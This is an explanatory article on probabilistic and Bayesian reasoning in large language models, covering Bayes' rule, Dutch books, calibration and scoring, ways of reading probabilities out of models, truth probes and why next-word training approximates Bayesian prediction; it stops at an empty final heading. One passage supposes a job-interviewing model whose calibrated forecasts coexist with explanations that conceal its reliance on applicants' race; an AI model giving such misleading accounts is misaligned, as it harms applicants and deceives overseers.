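# Probabilistic and Bayesian Reasoning in Large Language Models

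## What does it mean for a language model to reason in a Bayesian way?

Bayesian reasoning means assigning each possibility a probability between 0 and 1, updating those probabilities by a fixed rule when evidence comes in, and using them to make decisions. It is named after Thomas Bayes, whose essay on the doctrine of chances appeared in 1763. People now ask large language models for probabilities, such as the chance that a diagnosis is correct, that a candidate will win an election, or that the model's own answer is right. Experiments are needed to determine how closely the models follow Bayesian theory when they handle these probabilities. The existing experiments do not all test the same thing, because researchers use the word "Bayesian" for several different properties.

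### What a language model outputs

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network uses the text so far to compute a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A standard formula turns these scores into probabilities. The software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again.

At every step, a language model produces a probability distribution over the next token. After the words "The patient has", a model might give the token "a" a probability of 0.2 and the token "cancer" a probability of 0.01. Neither number is the probability that the patient has cancer. To get that probability, researchers either ask the model to write a percentage or restrict the question to a short list of answers. For such a list, *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) computes the model's distribution over the answers exactly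 from the logits.

Many models also have a reasoning mode, in which they write intermediate steps before answering. Each step becomes part of the input for the next, so the model can write down a prevalence, multiply it by another number and use the result in later steps. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) describes this as additional computation, since the model can use as many extra tokens as the problem seems to require, rather than only those it needs to output the probabilities. Some models can also run code, so an ordinary program can do the arithmetic.

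### Bayes' rule and a medical test

The usual worked example is breast cancer screening, here with figures from *What are natural frequencies?* (Gigerenzer, 2011). In a certain region, 1% of women have breast cancer. The probability that a mammogram comes out positive is 90% if a woman has breast cancer (the test's sensitivity) and 9% if she does not (the false positive rate). If a woman tests positive, how likely is it that she has cancer?

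The 1% is the prior, the probability of the hypothesis before the evidence. The 90% and the 9% are likelihoods, meaning the probability of the evidence if a given hypothesis is true. Bayes' rule combines them into the posterior, the probability of the hypothesis after the evidence:

P(cancer | positive) = (0.01 × 0.90) / (0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.09) = 0.009 / 0.0981 ≈ 9.2%

Counting people gives the same answer. Of 1,000 women, 10 have cancer, and 9 of those test positive. Of the 990 without cancer, about 89 also test positive. So about 98 women test positive, and 9 of them, or about 9%, have cancer.

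Most people get this wrong, including doctors. When Gigerenzer put the question to 160 gynaecologists, 60% answered 80% to 90%, which is close to the test's sensitivity but about nine times the correct answer. In *Boosting for insight and/or boosting for agency?*, Feufel, Keller and colleagues (2023) gave 577 final-year medical students a problem of the same type, and only about a third solved it. Twice as many solved a similar problem stated as counts of people.

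The rule is easier to use with odds, the probability that a hypothesis is true divided by the probability that it is false. The prior odds of cancer are 1 to 99. The likelihood ratio, which measures how much better the evidence fits one hypothesis than the other, is 0.90 / 0.09 = 10. Multiplying the two gives posterior odds of 10 to 99, which is the same 9.2% probability as before. If the woman takes a second, independent test and it is also positive, the old posterior becomes the new prior. Multiplying by 10 again gives odds of 100 to 99, a probability of 50.3%.

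The 50.3% figure is correct only if the two tests are independent. In particular, among healthy women, a false alarm on the first test must not make a false alarm on the second more likely. If a harmless cyst caused the first false alarm and will cause another, the second test adds almost no information, and 50.3% is far too high even though the arithmetic is right.

### The coin

Many tests of language models replace the patient with a coin of unknown bias, because the correct answer then has a simple formula. The hypotheses are all the possible biases θ between 0 and 1, and a uniform prior treats them alike. After h heads in t flips, the likelihood of a bias θ is θ^h × (1 − θ)^(t − h). Multiplying this by the prior and rescaling gives the posterior over θ. Averaging θ over that posterior gives the posterior predictive, the probability that the next flip comes up heads:

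P(heads next) = (1 + h) / (2 + t)

Seven heads in ten flips give an estimate of 8/12, or 0.667, slightly below the raw frequency of 0.7. The formula works as if two imaginary flips, one head and one tail, had come before the real ones. The imaginary flips matter less as real ones accumulate, so 700 heads in 1,000 flips give 0.6996. The order of the flips makes no difference because the formula uses only the number of heads and the number of tails.

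Someone who starts out nearly sure that the coin is fair, with a prior worth 50 imaginary heads and 50 tails, correctly gets 57/110, or 0.518, from the same ten flips. When a researcher marks a model's answer of 0.52 wrong and 0.667 right, that judgment depends on the prior the test prescribed.

### Coherence and the Dutch book

Probabilities must be coherent, meaning that they satisfy the axioms of probability, before anyone can update them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives the usual axioms: every probability lies between 0 and 1, a logical truth has probability 1, and if two claims cannot both be true, the probability that one or the other is true is the sum of their probabilities. It follows that the probabilities of a claim and its negation sum to 1.

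A Dutch book is a set of bets, each fair by someone's stated probabilities, that together guarantee that person a loss. Filbry and colleagues give a short example. Exactly one of A and B will happen, and an agent gives A a probability of 0.6 and B a probability of 0.5. By its own numbers the agent should accept both of these bets:

- pay 0.60 for a ticket worth 1 if A happens
- pay 0.50 for a ticket worth 1 if B happens

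The agent pays 1.10 and gets back 1, whatever happens. If the two probabilities had summed to less than one, the bookmaker would have bought the tickets instead of selling them. Every violation of the axioms allows a set of bets that guarantees the agent a loss. In 1955 R. Sherman Lehman and John Kemeny separately proved the converse for finite sets of bets, that an agent that obeys the axioms cannot be made to lose in this way.

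A Dutch book can also be spread over time. *Supplement to Bayesian Epistemology* (Talbott, 2008) gives an example in which an agent makes three small bets, the third later than the other two, and loses two cents whatever happens. Philosophers use Dutch books of this kind to argue that agents should update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, whereas the simpler kind only supports following the probability axioms at a single moment.

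Checking coherence takes no knowledge of the world. A researcher can test a model's probabilities for an election in 2050 today.

### Calibration and scores

Calibration measures how well a forecaster's probabilities match what actually happens. About 70% of the claims to which a forecaster assigns a 70% probability should turn out true. If it rains on only 40 of the 100 days with a 70% forecast of rain, the forecaster is badly calibrated.

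Good calibration is not enough to make a good forecaster. *Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2022) uses an example in which rainy and sunny days alternate, and compares forecasters on three scores, where lower is better. The calibration score is the average squared gap between a forecast and how often it rained on the days with that forecast. The refinement score is the average variance of the weather among days with the same forecast. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between forecasts and outcomes, with rain coded as 1 and no rain as 0, and it equals the sum of the other two.

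| Forecast on rainy days | Forecast on dry days | Calibration score | Refinement score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 75% | 25% | 0.0625 | 0 | 0.0625 |

If it rains on half of all days, a forecaster who always says 50% is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't distinguish rainy days from dry ones. A forecaster who says 75% before every rainy day and 25% before every dry day is miscalibrated but has a much better Brier score. Relabelling 75% as 100% and 25% as 0% would make these forecasts perfect, but relabelling can't improve the constant 50% forecast because it is the same every day.

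Foster and Hart also recall a theorem that Foster proved with Rakesh Vohra in 1998: a randomised procedure can guarantee calibrated forecasts whatever the weather does, with no meteorological knowledge at all. A good calibration figure is therefore poor evidence of expertise when it stands alone. (Terms differ between authors. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) writes the Brier score as calibration plus uncertainty minus refinement, so there a high refinement term is the good one.)

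The Brier score is a proper scoring rule. *Proper Calibeating* (2026) calls a rule proper if the expected loss is smallest when the forecast equals the true distribution of the outcome, so a forecaster does best on average by reporting what it believes. If a forecaster believes that rain has a 70% chance, reporting 0.7 gives an expected Brier score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21, while reporting 0.9 gives 0.25 and reporting 1 gives 0.30. If the score were the plain distance between forecast and outcome, reporting 0.7 would give an expected score of 0.42 and reporting 1 would give 0.30, so the forecaster would do better by exaggerating.

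Where the correct posterior is known, as with the coin, researchers can compare the model's answer with it directly and need not wait for outcomes. The usual measure is the KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(x) × log( p(x) / q(x) )

Here p is the reference posterior, the correct answer in the test, and q is the model's. In the mammogram case, p gives cancer a probability of 9.2%. A model that answers 12% has a divergence of 0.004 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), while a model that answers 80%, like many of the gynaecologists, has a divergence of 1.18. Swapping p and q changes the second figure to 1.43, so the result depends on which order a paper uses. Filbry and colleagues put the reference first because that order heavily penalises a model for ruling out a hypothesis that is still possible. An answer of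 exactly zero for such a hypothesis would make the divergence infinite, so they raise any answer below one in a million to that value.

### Four requirements under one word

A claim that a model "reasons in a Bayesian way" can mean that its probabilities are coherent, that it updates them correctly, that they are calibrated against actual outcomes, or that its choices follow from those probabilities. None of these properties guarantees the others, as the examples so far show.

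Suppose a doctor tells every woman, both before and after her mammogram, that she has an 80% chance of cancer and a 20% chance of being free of it, then sends her home without treatment. The doctor's probabilities are coherent because they sum to one, but they are inaccurate, they don't change with the test result, and the doctor doesn't act on them. A second doctor starts by giving every woman a 50% chance of cancer and a 40% chance of being healthy. After a positive test, this doctor multiplies the odds of cancer by ten and divides the odds of health by ten, reaching 91% and 6%. The update is the right size, but the probabilities sum to less than one both before and after it, and only about 9% of the women told "91%" have cancer.

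Calibration alone does not make a forecast useful. Suppose a third doctor ignores the test and tells every woman that her chance of cancer is 1%. Across 1,000 women this is perfectly calibrated, since 10 of them do have cancer, but it is nearly useless because it doesn't help decide whom to call back. The Brier score hardly shows the difference: it is 0.0099 for this doctor and 0.0092 for one who applies Bayes' rule to every test result. When a disease is rare, almost any low forecast scores well, so a low Brier score means little unless it is compared with the score from always forecasting the base rate.

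*A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (Höltgen, 2026) has an example about choosing whether to carry an umbrella. Carrying one on a dry day has a loss of 1, getting caught in the rain without one has a loss of 3, and the other outcomes have no loss. If p is the probability of rain, the expected loss is 1 − p with the umbrella and 3p without it, so carrying it has the lower expected loss whenever p is above 0.25. Suppose a desert dweller assigns 0.6 to rain and 0.6 to no rain every morning, and carries an umbrella every day. That choice minimizes the expected loss calculated from those numbers, even though they are incoherent (they sum to more than 1), never change and are unrelated to the desert's weather.

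The umbrella example also shows why good choices are weak evidence about beliefs, since forecasts of 0.3 and 0.9 lead to the same act. This affects how to interpret experiments like the one in *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* (van Steenkiste and Linzen, 2026), which used a "Bayesian assistant", a program that keeps a probability distribution over a simulated traveller's preferences and updates it by Bayes' rule after each flight the traveller chooses. The experiment measured how often a language model recommended the same flight as the assistant. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs* (2026) objects that such agreement can be superficial, because many beliefs lead to the same policy for ranking the available actions, and many policies lead to the same action.

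The requirements are still connected. Höltgen proves that if forecasts are calibrated within each group of events that matter equally to the decision-maker, the policy with the highest expected utility also yields the highest actual total utility. He also shows that if a forecaster is perfectly calibrated on "rain" but breaks the probability axioms on a single "no rain" forecast, the forecasts will lead some people to a worse decision, depending on their utilities.

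Researchers test language models on these requirements separately, and meeting one does not show that a model meets another. Filbry and colleagues measure coherence, closeness to the correct posterior and success at a task, but exclude calibration, which they consider an external criterion. *From Drift to Coherence* tests only whether a model's predictions stay consistent with one another over time. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) covers only updating.

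### Why these count as norms, and the main doubt

Frank Ramsey in 1926 and Bruno de Finetti a few years later independently argued that rationality requires coherent degrees of belief. Beliefs guide action, so a person's degrees of belief can be measured by the bets they would accept, and someone whose degrees of belief are incoherent would accept a set of bets that together guarantee a loss. Critics reply that a person can decline to bet, and that a bookmaker could use the same incoherence to offer them bets that guarantee a gain.

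Partly for this reason, some philosophers prefer an argument from accuracy, which doesn't depend on betting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* traces it to James Joyce in 1998. The agent with 0.6 for A and 0.5 for B would have been more accurate with the coherent pair 0.55 and 0.45, whichever happened. Its squared errors would have summed to 0.405 rather than 0.41 if A happened, and to 0.605 rather than 0.61 if B happened.

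Strict Bayesian updating allows a change of belief only in response to new evidence, but reasoning alone can also justify one. In 1915 Einstein worked out that his new theory implied an oddity in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about for decades. He rightly became more confident in the theory, though he had no new data. Similarly, a language model in a reasoning mode may move its answer from 80% to 9% after a page of arithmetic on an unchanged prompt. Strict updating doesn't allow for this improvement because it assumes an agent that has already drawn every logical consequence of what it knows.

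The main doubt about Bayesian reasoning is where the priors should come from, since Bayes' rule turns priors into posteriors but does not supply the priors. Even after a hundred black ravens, coherence and Bayes' rule do not determine whether to expect the next one to be black, because some coherent priors lead one to expect a different color. Subjective Bayesians accept any coherent prior. Objective Bayesians want probability spread evenly over certain possibilities unless there is a reason to do otherwise, but they disagree about which possibilities. Taking the prior from a published prevalence still involves a choice, because the figure depends on how patients are grouped. Höltgen gives the example of the actress Angelina Jolie, whose doctors put her risk of breast cancer at 87%, presumably from data on women with the same genetic mutation. Doctors who grouped patients differently could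 have given her another figure.

Bayesian reasoning requires a list of hypotheses as well as a prior, and a hypothesis that starts with zero probability stays at zero whatever the evidence. Experimenters can write the prior and the full list of hypotheses into the prompt, but that works less well for open-ended questions. In a guessing game where the hidden animal may be any that exists, Filbry and colleagues had the model keep a short list of candidates and revise it every round, which they describe as a necessary departure from strict Bayesian updating.

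## How is a probability read out of a language model, and is it a belief?

Researchers get a probability from a language model with a readout, a method that converts the model's token probabilities, text, activations or weights into a probability. The model contains no single number for how probable a claim is, and two readouts of the same model can give very different probabilities for the same question. A reported probability therefore means little without knowing which readout produced it.

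### Token probabilities of the answers

The method that takes the least compute is to ask the model a question with a fixed list of answers and look at the probabilities of the tokens that would begin each answer. Li, He and Li (2026) used this method in *Beyond Calibration* on Qwen3.8-27B, whose weights are public. They asked a yes/no question, took the 100 most likely next tokens, separately added up the probabilities of those meaning "yes" and those meaning "no", and divided each sum by the total of the two. The network runs once and generates no text, but the researcher needs access to the token probabilities.

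The division hides how much probability went to other tokens. If "yes" and "no" together have only 5%, the model would most likely have written something else, so Li and colleagues also logged their total before the division. The first token also may not match the answer the model would go on to write, different spellings of an answer split its probability, and some label tokens are more likely than others regardless of the question.

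Multiple-choice questions add position bias, a tendency to favour an answer because of its place in the list. *BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests of how models update on evidence, corrects for this bias by asking a question with K options K times. The answers shift one place each time, so each appears once in every position.

Suppose a model's odds on heads would be 3 to 2 (60%) without position bias, and that being listed first doubles an answer's odds. Listing heads first gives odds of 3 to 1 (75%), and listing tails first gives 3 to 4 (43%). Taking the square root of 3 × 0.75 gives 1.5, the original odds of 3 to 2. This correction is exact only if a position multiplies the odds by the same factor for every answer. It also doesn't remove a preference for the word "heads" itself.

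Even an unbiased readout of this kind can leave out a lot. A Bayesian with a uniform prior over a coin's bias gives heads a probability of 0.5 before any flips and again after 500 heads in 1,000 flips, although the posterior is by then far narrower than the prior. Samanta and colleagues note that they cannot recover a model's full posterior from its probability for the next flip.

### Probabilities stated in words

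Anyone can ask a chatbot for a percentage without access to the model's internals. The answer takes a few extra tokens, or many more if the model reasons first. Li and colleagues had Qwen write one probability for "yes" and one for "no", then rescaled the two to sum to one. Rescaling hides the error when the original numbers don't sum to one. If a model writes 0.7 for "yes" and 0.6 for "no", the recorded "yes" is 0.54. To test whether the answers are consistent, an experimenter has to ask about the negated claim separately.

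Li and colleagues compared first-token probabilities with stated ones on 480 pairs of a statement and its negation. The two "yes" probabilities in a pair should sum to 1. The sum averaged about 0.74 with first-token probabilities and 1.05 with stated ones, so the same model erred in opposite directions on the same questions. With first-token probabilities, Qwen answered "no" to both the statement and its negation in 196 pairs.

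A stated percentage is still generated text. Hume (2026) points out in *Jev's Architecture Unmasked* that the probability that a model writes "90% confident" does not establish a 90% probability that it is right. The percentage can also be ambiguous. *Are language models rational?* (2024) distinguishes being 99% confident that Paris is in France from believing that there is a 99% chance that it is. When a model writes "50%" about a fair coin, it may be repeating a chance given in the prompt, while "50%" about a country's capital expresses doubt.

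### Repeated samples and semantic entropy

A third method is to ask the model the same question many times and count the answers. This needs no access to the model's internals, but a precise estimate takes many queries. If the true share of "yes" answers is 70%, the estimate has a standard error of about 14 percentage points with ten samples and about 5 with a hundred.

Counting is harder when answers are free text, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" are different strings with the same meaning. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues addressed this in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024). Their method puts two answers in one group if each implies the other, which a second language model can judge, and then computes the entropy over the groups:

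H = −Σ p(c) × log p(c)

Here p(c) is the share of probability in group c. If seven of ten answers mean Paris and three mean Lyon, the entropy is 0.61 nats. If all ten mean Paris, the entropy is zero, even if each is worded differently. Counting each wording as a separate answer would give 2.30 nats.

Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, a wrong answer had a higher semantic entropy than a right one about 79% of the time, compared with 69% for entropy computed without grouping answers by meaning. The method can't detect an error if the model gives the same wrong answer every time, because the semantic entropy is then zero.

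### One question, three numbers

In an invented example, someone asks a model whether the Tagus is longer than the Ebro. The model gives the token "Yes" a probability of 0.45 and "No" 0.27, and the remaining 0.28 goes to other first tokens, such as "The". The first-token readout divides the probability of "Yes" by the total for "Yes" and "No", which gives 0.45 / 0.72, or 62.5%. When asked for a percentage, the same model writes "85%".

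Sampling one-word answers would again give 62.5% in the long run, provided the software draws tokens with their original probabilities. Many applications use a lower temperature, a setting T that raises each probability to the power 1/T before rescaling them to sum to 1. At a temperature of 0.5, the probabilities are squared, and "Yes" comes up 73.5% of the time. The share may change again if the model reasons before answering.

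None of the three figures contains an arithmetic error. The first describes the next word, the second is a number in a piece of text, and the third is a frequency under one software setting. A program that acts on "yes" only above 70% would act on the second and third but not the first.

### What preference training did to token probabilities

After a model has learned to predict text, developers usually train it further on human ratings of its answers. OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report (2023) compared the model's token probabilities before and after this stage on part of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. The average gap between these probabilities and the model's accuracy rose from 0.007 to 0.074, so a well-calibrated model became noticeably less calibrated.

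Training on text prediction uses a logarithmic score, which is proper, so a model does best by matching the true frequencies. Training on ratings instead rewards the better answer. If "yes" earns a point 70% of the time and "no" 30% of the time, a model that answers "yes" with probability p has an expected score of 0.7p + 0.3(1 − p), which is highest at p = 1. Developers usually add a penalty for moving far from the original model, which weakens the push towards certainty but doesn't remove it.

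Later in 2023, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues reported in *Just Ask for Calibration* that percentages stated by chat models were often better calibrated than the same models' token probabilities, with roughly half the calibration error. Preference training had therefore not erased the information about uncertainty. In the 2026 results from Li and colleagues, Qwen's stated probabilities were also more coherent than its first-token probabilities. Their sums differed from one by 0.122 on average, compared with 0.293 for the first-token probabilities. Li and colleagues did not test Qwen before its preference training, so their experiment cannot identify that training as the cause.

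### Probes on internal activations

A probe is a small model that takes some of a language model's internal activations and outputs a verdict or a probability. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, compare probing to inferring from a brain scan whether someone believes a claim. To build a probe, a researcher feeds the language model sentences known to be true or false, records the activations at the last token in one layer, and trains the probe to separate the two groups. The finished probe takes little compute to run, but building it requires access to the network and usually labelled sentences.

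Azaria and Mitchell built such probes in 2023. Their data included sentences like "Penguins can fly" but no negated ones like "Penguins cannot fly". When Levinstein and Herrmann added negations, accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, which is roughly chance. This happened even after the probes had some training on other negated sentences. The probes had apparently learned some property that coincided with truth in the original data.

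Burns and colleagues tried to avoid labels by searching for a quantity that behaves like a probability, in that its values for a statement and its negation sum to about one. Their method proved fragile because many properties other than truth pass that test, including whether most Westerners believe the statement.

### Distributions over the weights

All these readouts treat the network's weights as fixed. A fully Bayesian treatment would start with a prior over the weights, update it on the training data, and average predictions over the posterior. The exact calculation is infeasible for a network with millions of weights. The Laplace approximation replaces the posterior with a Gaussian centred on the trained weights. This Gaussian is narrow in directions where a small change to the weights greatly increases training error, and wide in directions where a change makes little difference.

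Edeling and Coveney (2026), in *Scalable AI Uncertainty Quantification via Generalized Laplace Active Subspaces*, keep only the few steepest directions. In each one, the variance is

σⱼ² = 1 / (β × λⱼ + 1/σ₀²)

where λⱼ is the curvature of the error, σ₀² is the prior variance and β sets how heavily the data count. In standard Bayesian updating, β grows with the number of training examples. Edeling and Coveney prefer a version without that growth, so its uncertainty does not shrink just because there are more data, as the posterior for a coin does.

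Edeling and Coveney tested the method by predicting the strength of concrete, using a model with about a million weights and 1,030 samples. Their version needed three directions for its 90% intervals to contain 90% of the held-out results. The standard version reached only about 60% with fifty directions. They chose the number of directions using the same held-out data, so these coverage figures are not an independent test of calibration.

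The only language model Edeling and Coveney tested writes chemical formulas and has 1.6 million weights. With its weights fixed, 8,692 of 10,000 generated strings were valid molecules. Drawing weights from the preferred distribution cut this to 6,863 with one direction and 4,435 with three, while the standard version changed almost nothing. Edeling and Coveney had not expected better predictions, because the model was already reasonably calibrated at the token level. Highfield (2026), in *How Science Works*, notes that nobody has yet shown that the method detects hallucinations in a chatbot.

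An older variant, Laplace-LoRA, is closer to practical use with language models. It puts a distribution only over the small set of weights added in fine-tuning, and Edeling and Coveney report that it improves the calibration of fine-tuned models.

### Typed-decision models

Some developers now sell probabilities directly. A typed-decision model answers a declared yes/no or multiple-choice question with probabilities and writes no text. TypeSafe AI released one, called Jev, in September 2026.

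A request to Jev contains a "state", such as an email or a customer record, and a list of questions about it. TypeSafe AI's *Introduction* describes three types of question: a Choice selects from named options, a Score rates the state on a scale, and a Noul gives the probability that a statement is true. Jevals' *What is Jev?* (2026) gives the example of a support ticket from a customer whose payouts kept failing. Jev gave a probability of 0.97 that the billing team should handle the ticket, 0.89 that the customer needed a reply that day, and 0.07 that the customer was requesting a refund.

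TypeSafe trained Jev with a method it calls Reinforcement Learning for Calibrated Decisions, which its founder describes in *Introducing System One Models and Jev* (Almeida, 2026). Developers train chat models instead for human preference or for answers that a program can check. The stated goal of TypeSafe's method is that answers with a probability of 80% should be correct about 80% of the time (AI Engineer, *Jev CEO*, 2026). Hume complains that TypeSafe has released neither the weights nor its research, so outsiders cannot examine how the training works. From 10,000 test calls and the company's description, Hume concludes that Jev reads its probabilities directly from the internal representations of a pretrained language model.

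Jev cannot invent text, because it produces none, and Almeida writes that it "can't hallucinate". It can still give a high probability to a wrong answer. Molas (2026), in *Jev can't be calibrated*, cites a user's test in which Jev gave a fair coin a 0.92 probability of landing heads. Jev also evaluates each question in isolation, so its answers to related questions need not agree, and Li and colleagues found that they agree only approximately.

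### Is any of these numbers a belief?

Herrmann and Levinstein reject the argument that language models lack beliefs because they only predict text. They reply that a system's training goal does not settle how the system achieves it. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, and humans came to track the truth in some domains because doing so helped them reproduce. A model might likewise represent whether sentences are true because this improves its predictions.

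They doubt that the usual way of measuring human beliefs, by offering bets, would work on a model. A researcher can promise to pay it by its Brier score, but it cannot receive the money and may not care about it. They therefore look for an internal representation of truth, and they propose four conditions, each of which a representation can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- Accuracy: it is mostly right about matters on which the model should have true beliefs, such as settled facts.
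- Coherence: it roughly obeys the probability axioms, covers compound sentences and survives rephrasing.
- Uniformity: the same method of decoding works across subjects, from cities to arithmetic.
- Use: the model relies on it in the right way when producing its output.

The failed probes show why accuracy or coherence alone is too weak a test of belief. Marks and Tegmark found in 2023 that the direction in the activations that separates true from false can differ between positive and negated statements about cities, which is some evidence against uniformity. To test whether the model uses such a direction, they altered the activations along it and measured the effect on the model's probabilities for "True" and "False".

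The four conditions are better suited to judging a measurement than to defining belief. Herrmann and Levinstein acknowledge that uniformity depends partly on the tools available, so if the conditions define belief, an unchanged model could come closer to having beliefs when someone invents a better probe. Their reasons for doubting evidence from behaviour are also weaker than in 2024, when they described models as systems that simply output text, because coding agents now choose and carry out actions. Whether a model's actions follow its stated probabilities is a separate empirical question.

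*Are language models rational?* raises a different objection: a token probability applies to a token, not a proposition, and measures how likely the token is to appear in a text. The objection holds for the earlier example of "cancer" after "The patient has", but is less convincing when the prompt is a yes/no question, since "yes" then stands for a definite claim. Even then, the probability of "yes" depends on habits of wording as well as support for the claim, as Qwen's double "no" answers suggest.

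Goldstein argues in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational* that because language models are next-word predictors, their probabilistic predictions about the world are guaranteed to be incoherent, which exposes them to a Dutch book. He also argues that their choices are guaranteed to be intransitive, meaning that they can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

The claim that next-word prediction alone guarantees incoherence is hard to accept. A network could store one coherent set of probabilities for a hundred claims and, when asked about any of them, put all its probability on the digits of the stored answer. It would still be predicting the next word, but its answers would be coherent, and so safe from the Dutch books that *Revealed Rationality* (2026) describes. A proof that incoherence is inevitable therefore needs a further premise about how real models learn, or about an unlimited range of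 questions. If the proof relies on unlimited questions, it applies to people and ordinary computers too.

The evidence is also mixed. *Revealed Rationality* reports Dutch books that work against actual language models, but describes the violations as "amenable to intervention". Li and colleagues cite a comparison with human judges in which GPT-5's probabilities for a claim and its negation summed almost perfectly to one. This result concerns only one of the axioms, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that incoherence must show up everywhere. Even if Goldstein is right, his conclusion is about ideal rationality, and the gynaecologists who misjudged the mammogram had beliefs even though they were far from ideal reasoners.

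People can also use these probabilities without deciding whether they are beliefs. On this view, a probability is a prediction, and it is useful if it helps someone foresee how many events in a set will occur. If Jev's refund probabilities for 1,000 tickets add up to 70, and about 70 of those customers do want refunds, the company can plan its staffing whatever is going on inside Jev. But the evidence covers only tickets like those checked. Molas objects that Jev returns the same probability for the same input whichever company sends it, even if the companies' customers differ.

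Herrmann and Levinstein accept that reliable uncertainty estimates can sometimes make it unnecessary to look inside a model. They want a measure of belief for cases where checking outcomes is not enough, such as when a model interviews job applicants and explains its recommendations. Its forecasts of who will do well could be perfectly calibrated even if its explanations concealed its reliance on an applicant's race.

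## Does training on next-word prediction produce Bayesian inference?

In pretraining, the first stage of training a language model, developers train a network to predict the next token in a very large collection of text. A mathematical argument shows that this task alone rewards Bayesian predictions, even though nobody programs Bayes' rule into the model. The argument is exact for an ideal predictor. Small networks trained on artificial data can come very close to this ideal. Large language models only approximate it, and the order of the evidence affects their predictions even when it should not.

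### Why log loss rewards the posterior predictive

During pretraining, a network that gave the actual next token a probability of q receives a loss of −log q. Training changes the weights to make the average loss smaller. Suppose that after a context c, the next token is y with probability p(y | c), and the network predicts q(y | c). The expected loss is then

−Σ p(y | c) × log q(y | c) = H(p) + KL(p ‖ q)

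The entropy H(p) is uncertainty that no predictor can remove. The KL divergence is zero only if the network's probabilities equal the true ones, so a network with the lowest possible loss must output the true probabilities.

Bayes' rule becomes relevant when the data have hidden sources. Suppose each training sequence records the flips of a different coin, the coins' probabilities of heads are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the network is trained only on the flips. Two thirds of the sequences that start with heads have heads again on the second flip, because coins that favour heads produce more of those sequences. If the network gives heads a probability of 2/3 on that second flip, its expected loss is 0.92 bits, which is the entropy of the flip. If it gives 0.9, its expected loss is 1.21 bits, and the extra 0.29 bits are the KL divergence between the true distribution and the prediction.

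The coin formula, (1 + h) / (2 + t), gives the same 2/3. This holds in general. If θ stands for the hidden source, the true probability of the next token is

p(y | c) = ∫ p(y | θ, c) p(θ | c) dθ

which is the posterior predictive. The prior is the frequency of each source in the training data. The network does not need to represent the sources or work out the integral, as long as its outputs match the result.

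This argument describes the best possible predictor, and a real network may fall short of it. The network needs enough capacity to represent the posterior predictive, and training has to find the right weights. Prompts also have to resemble the training data. The loss is an average over the contexts that occur in training, so the argument puts no limit on what the network predicts in a context that never occurs there.

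The argument also applies only to predictions about text. If most people who write about the mammogram problem answer 80%, a perfect predictor of their writing will give "80%" a high probability. That would be correct Bayesian inference about what the writer will say next, but a wrong answer about the patient. The argument also doesn't cover the later training on human ratings.

### Two origins of the idea

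In 2020 GPT-3 showed that a language model could pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt, which researchers call in-context learning. After "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", GPT-3's most likely continuation of "Marie Curie was" is "Polish". *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) explained this as inference about a hidden concept that shapes a whole document. For example, short encyclopedia biographies tend to give a name, then a nationality, then an occupation. A network that predicts such documents well has to infer the concept from the text so far, and it can use the same inference to find what the examples in a prompt have in common.

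A prompt of this kind doesn't look like a real biography, where one expects an occupation after "German", not "Mahatma Gandhi". Xie and colleagues proved that the inference can succeed anyway. They modelled each concept as a hidden Markov model, a process that moves between unseen states and emits tokens with probabilities that depend on the current state. They also assumed that the language model fits its training distribution perfectly. Each example then adds evidence for the right concept, while the unnatural joins between examples add a limited error. If the evidence per example exceeds the error, the weight of every wrong concept shrinks exponentially with the number of examples. Suppose each example provides 3 nats of evidence against a wrong concept and the joins offset at most 1 nat per example. Ten examples then cut the wrong concept's relative weight by a factor of at least e^20,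 about 500 million.

The theorem covers only which answer is most likely, not its probability, so a model could answer "Polish" correctly every time and still be badly calibrated. The theorem also requires the prompt's concept to be among those in the training data. Xie and colleagues supported it with experiments on small networks trained on synthetic documents. The networks learned in context only because the documents had hidden concepts. They were also sensitive to the order of the examples, which the theory does not explain.

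A month later, Müller, Hollmann and colleagues (2021), in *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference*, turned the log-loss argument into a practical tool. They worked with transformers, the type of network behind most language models, but trained them on artificial datasets instead of text. The researcher first chooses a prior over possible tasks. Training then repeats four steps:

1. Draw a task from the prior.
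2. Generate a small dataset from that task.
3. Hide one of the labels.
4. Train the network to predict the hidden label from the rest of the dataset.

Müller and colleagues proved that the loss in this procedure equals the expected KL divergence from the exact posterior predictive, plus a constant. Once trained, the network computes its prediction from a new dataset in a single pass, whereas standard Bayesian methods have to repeat a long calculation for every dataset.

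The main check used Gaussian processes, which are priors over curves, because their posterior predictive has an exact formula. The network's averages and confidence intervals were almost identical to the exact ones. On a harder version with no exact formula, the network came closer to the correct answer than two standard methods and ran more than 200 times faster than either. These networks have no positional encoding, the component that marks each token's position in the input, so the order of the data can't affect their predictions. Language models generally have one because word order changes meaning.

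Researchers now use such networks for tabular data and causal inference, according to *Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI* (2025). Other experiments support the basic result. In *Universal priors* (2026), a transformer's estimates were very close to the exact Bayesian ones under its training prior. *Dual Operating Modes of In-Context Learning* (2024) also reports a good approximation, but it became harder to achieve as the number of dimensions in the problem and components in the prior increased.

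### Exact tests on small transformers

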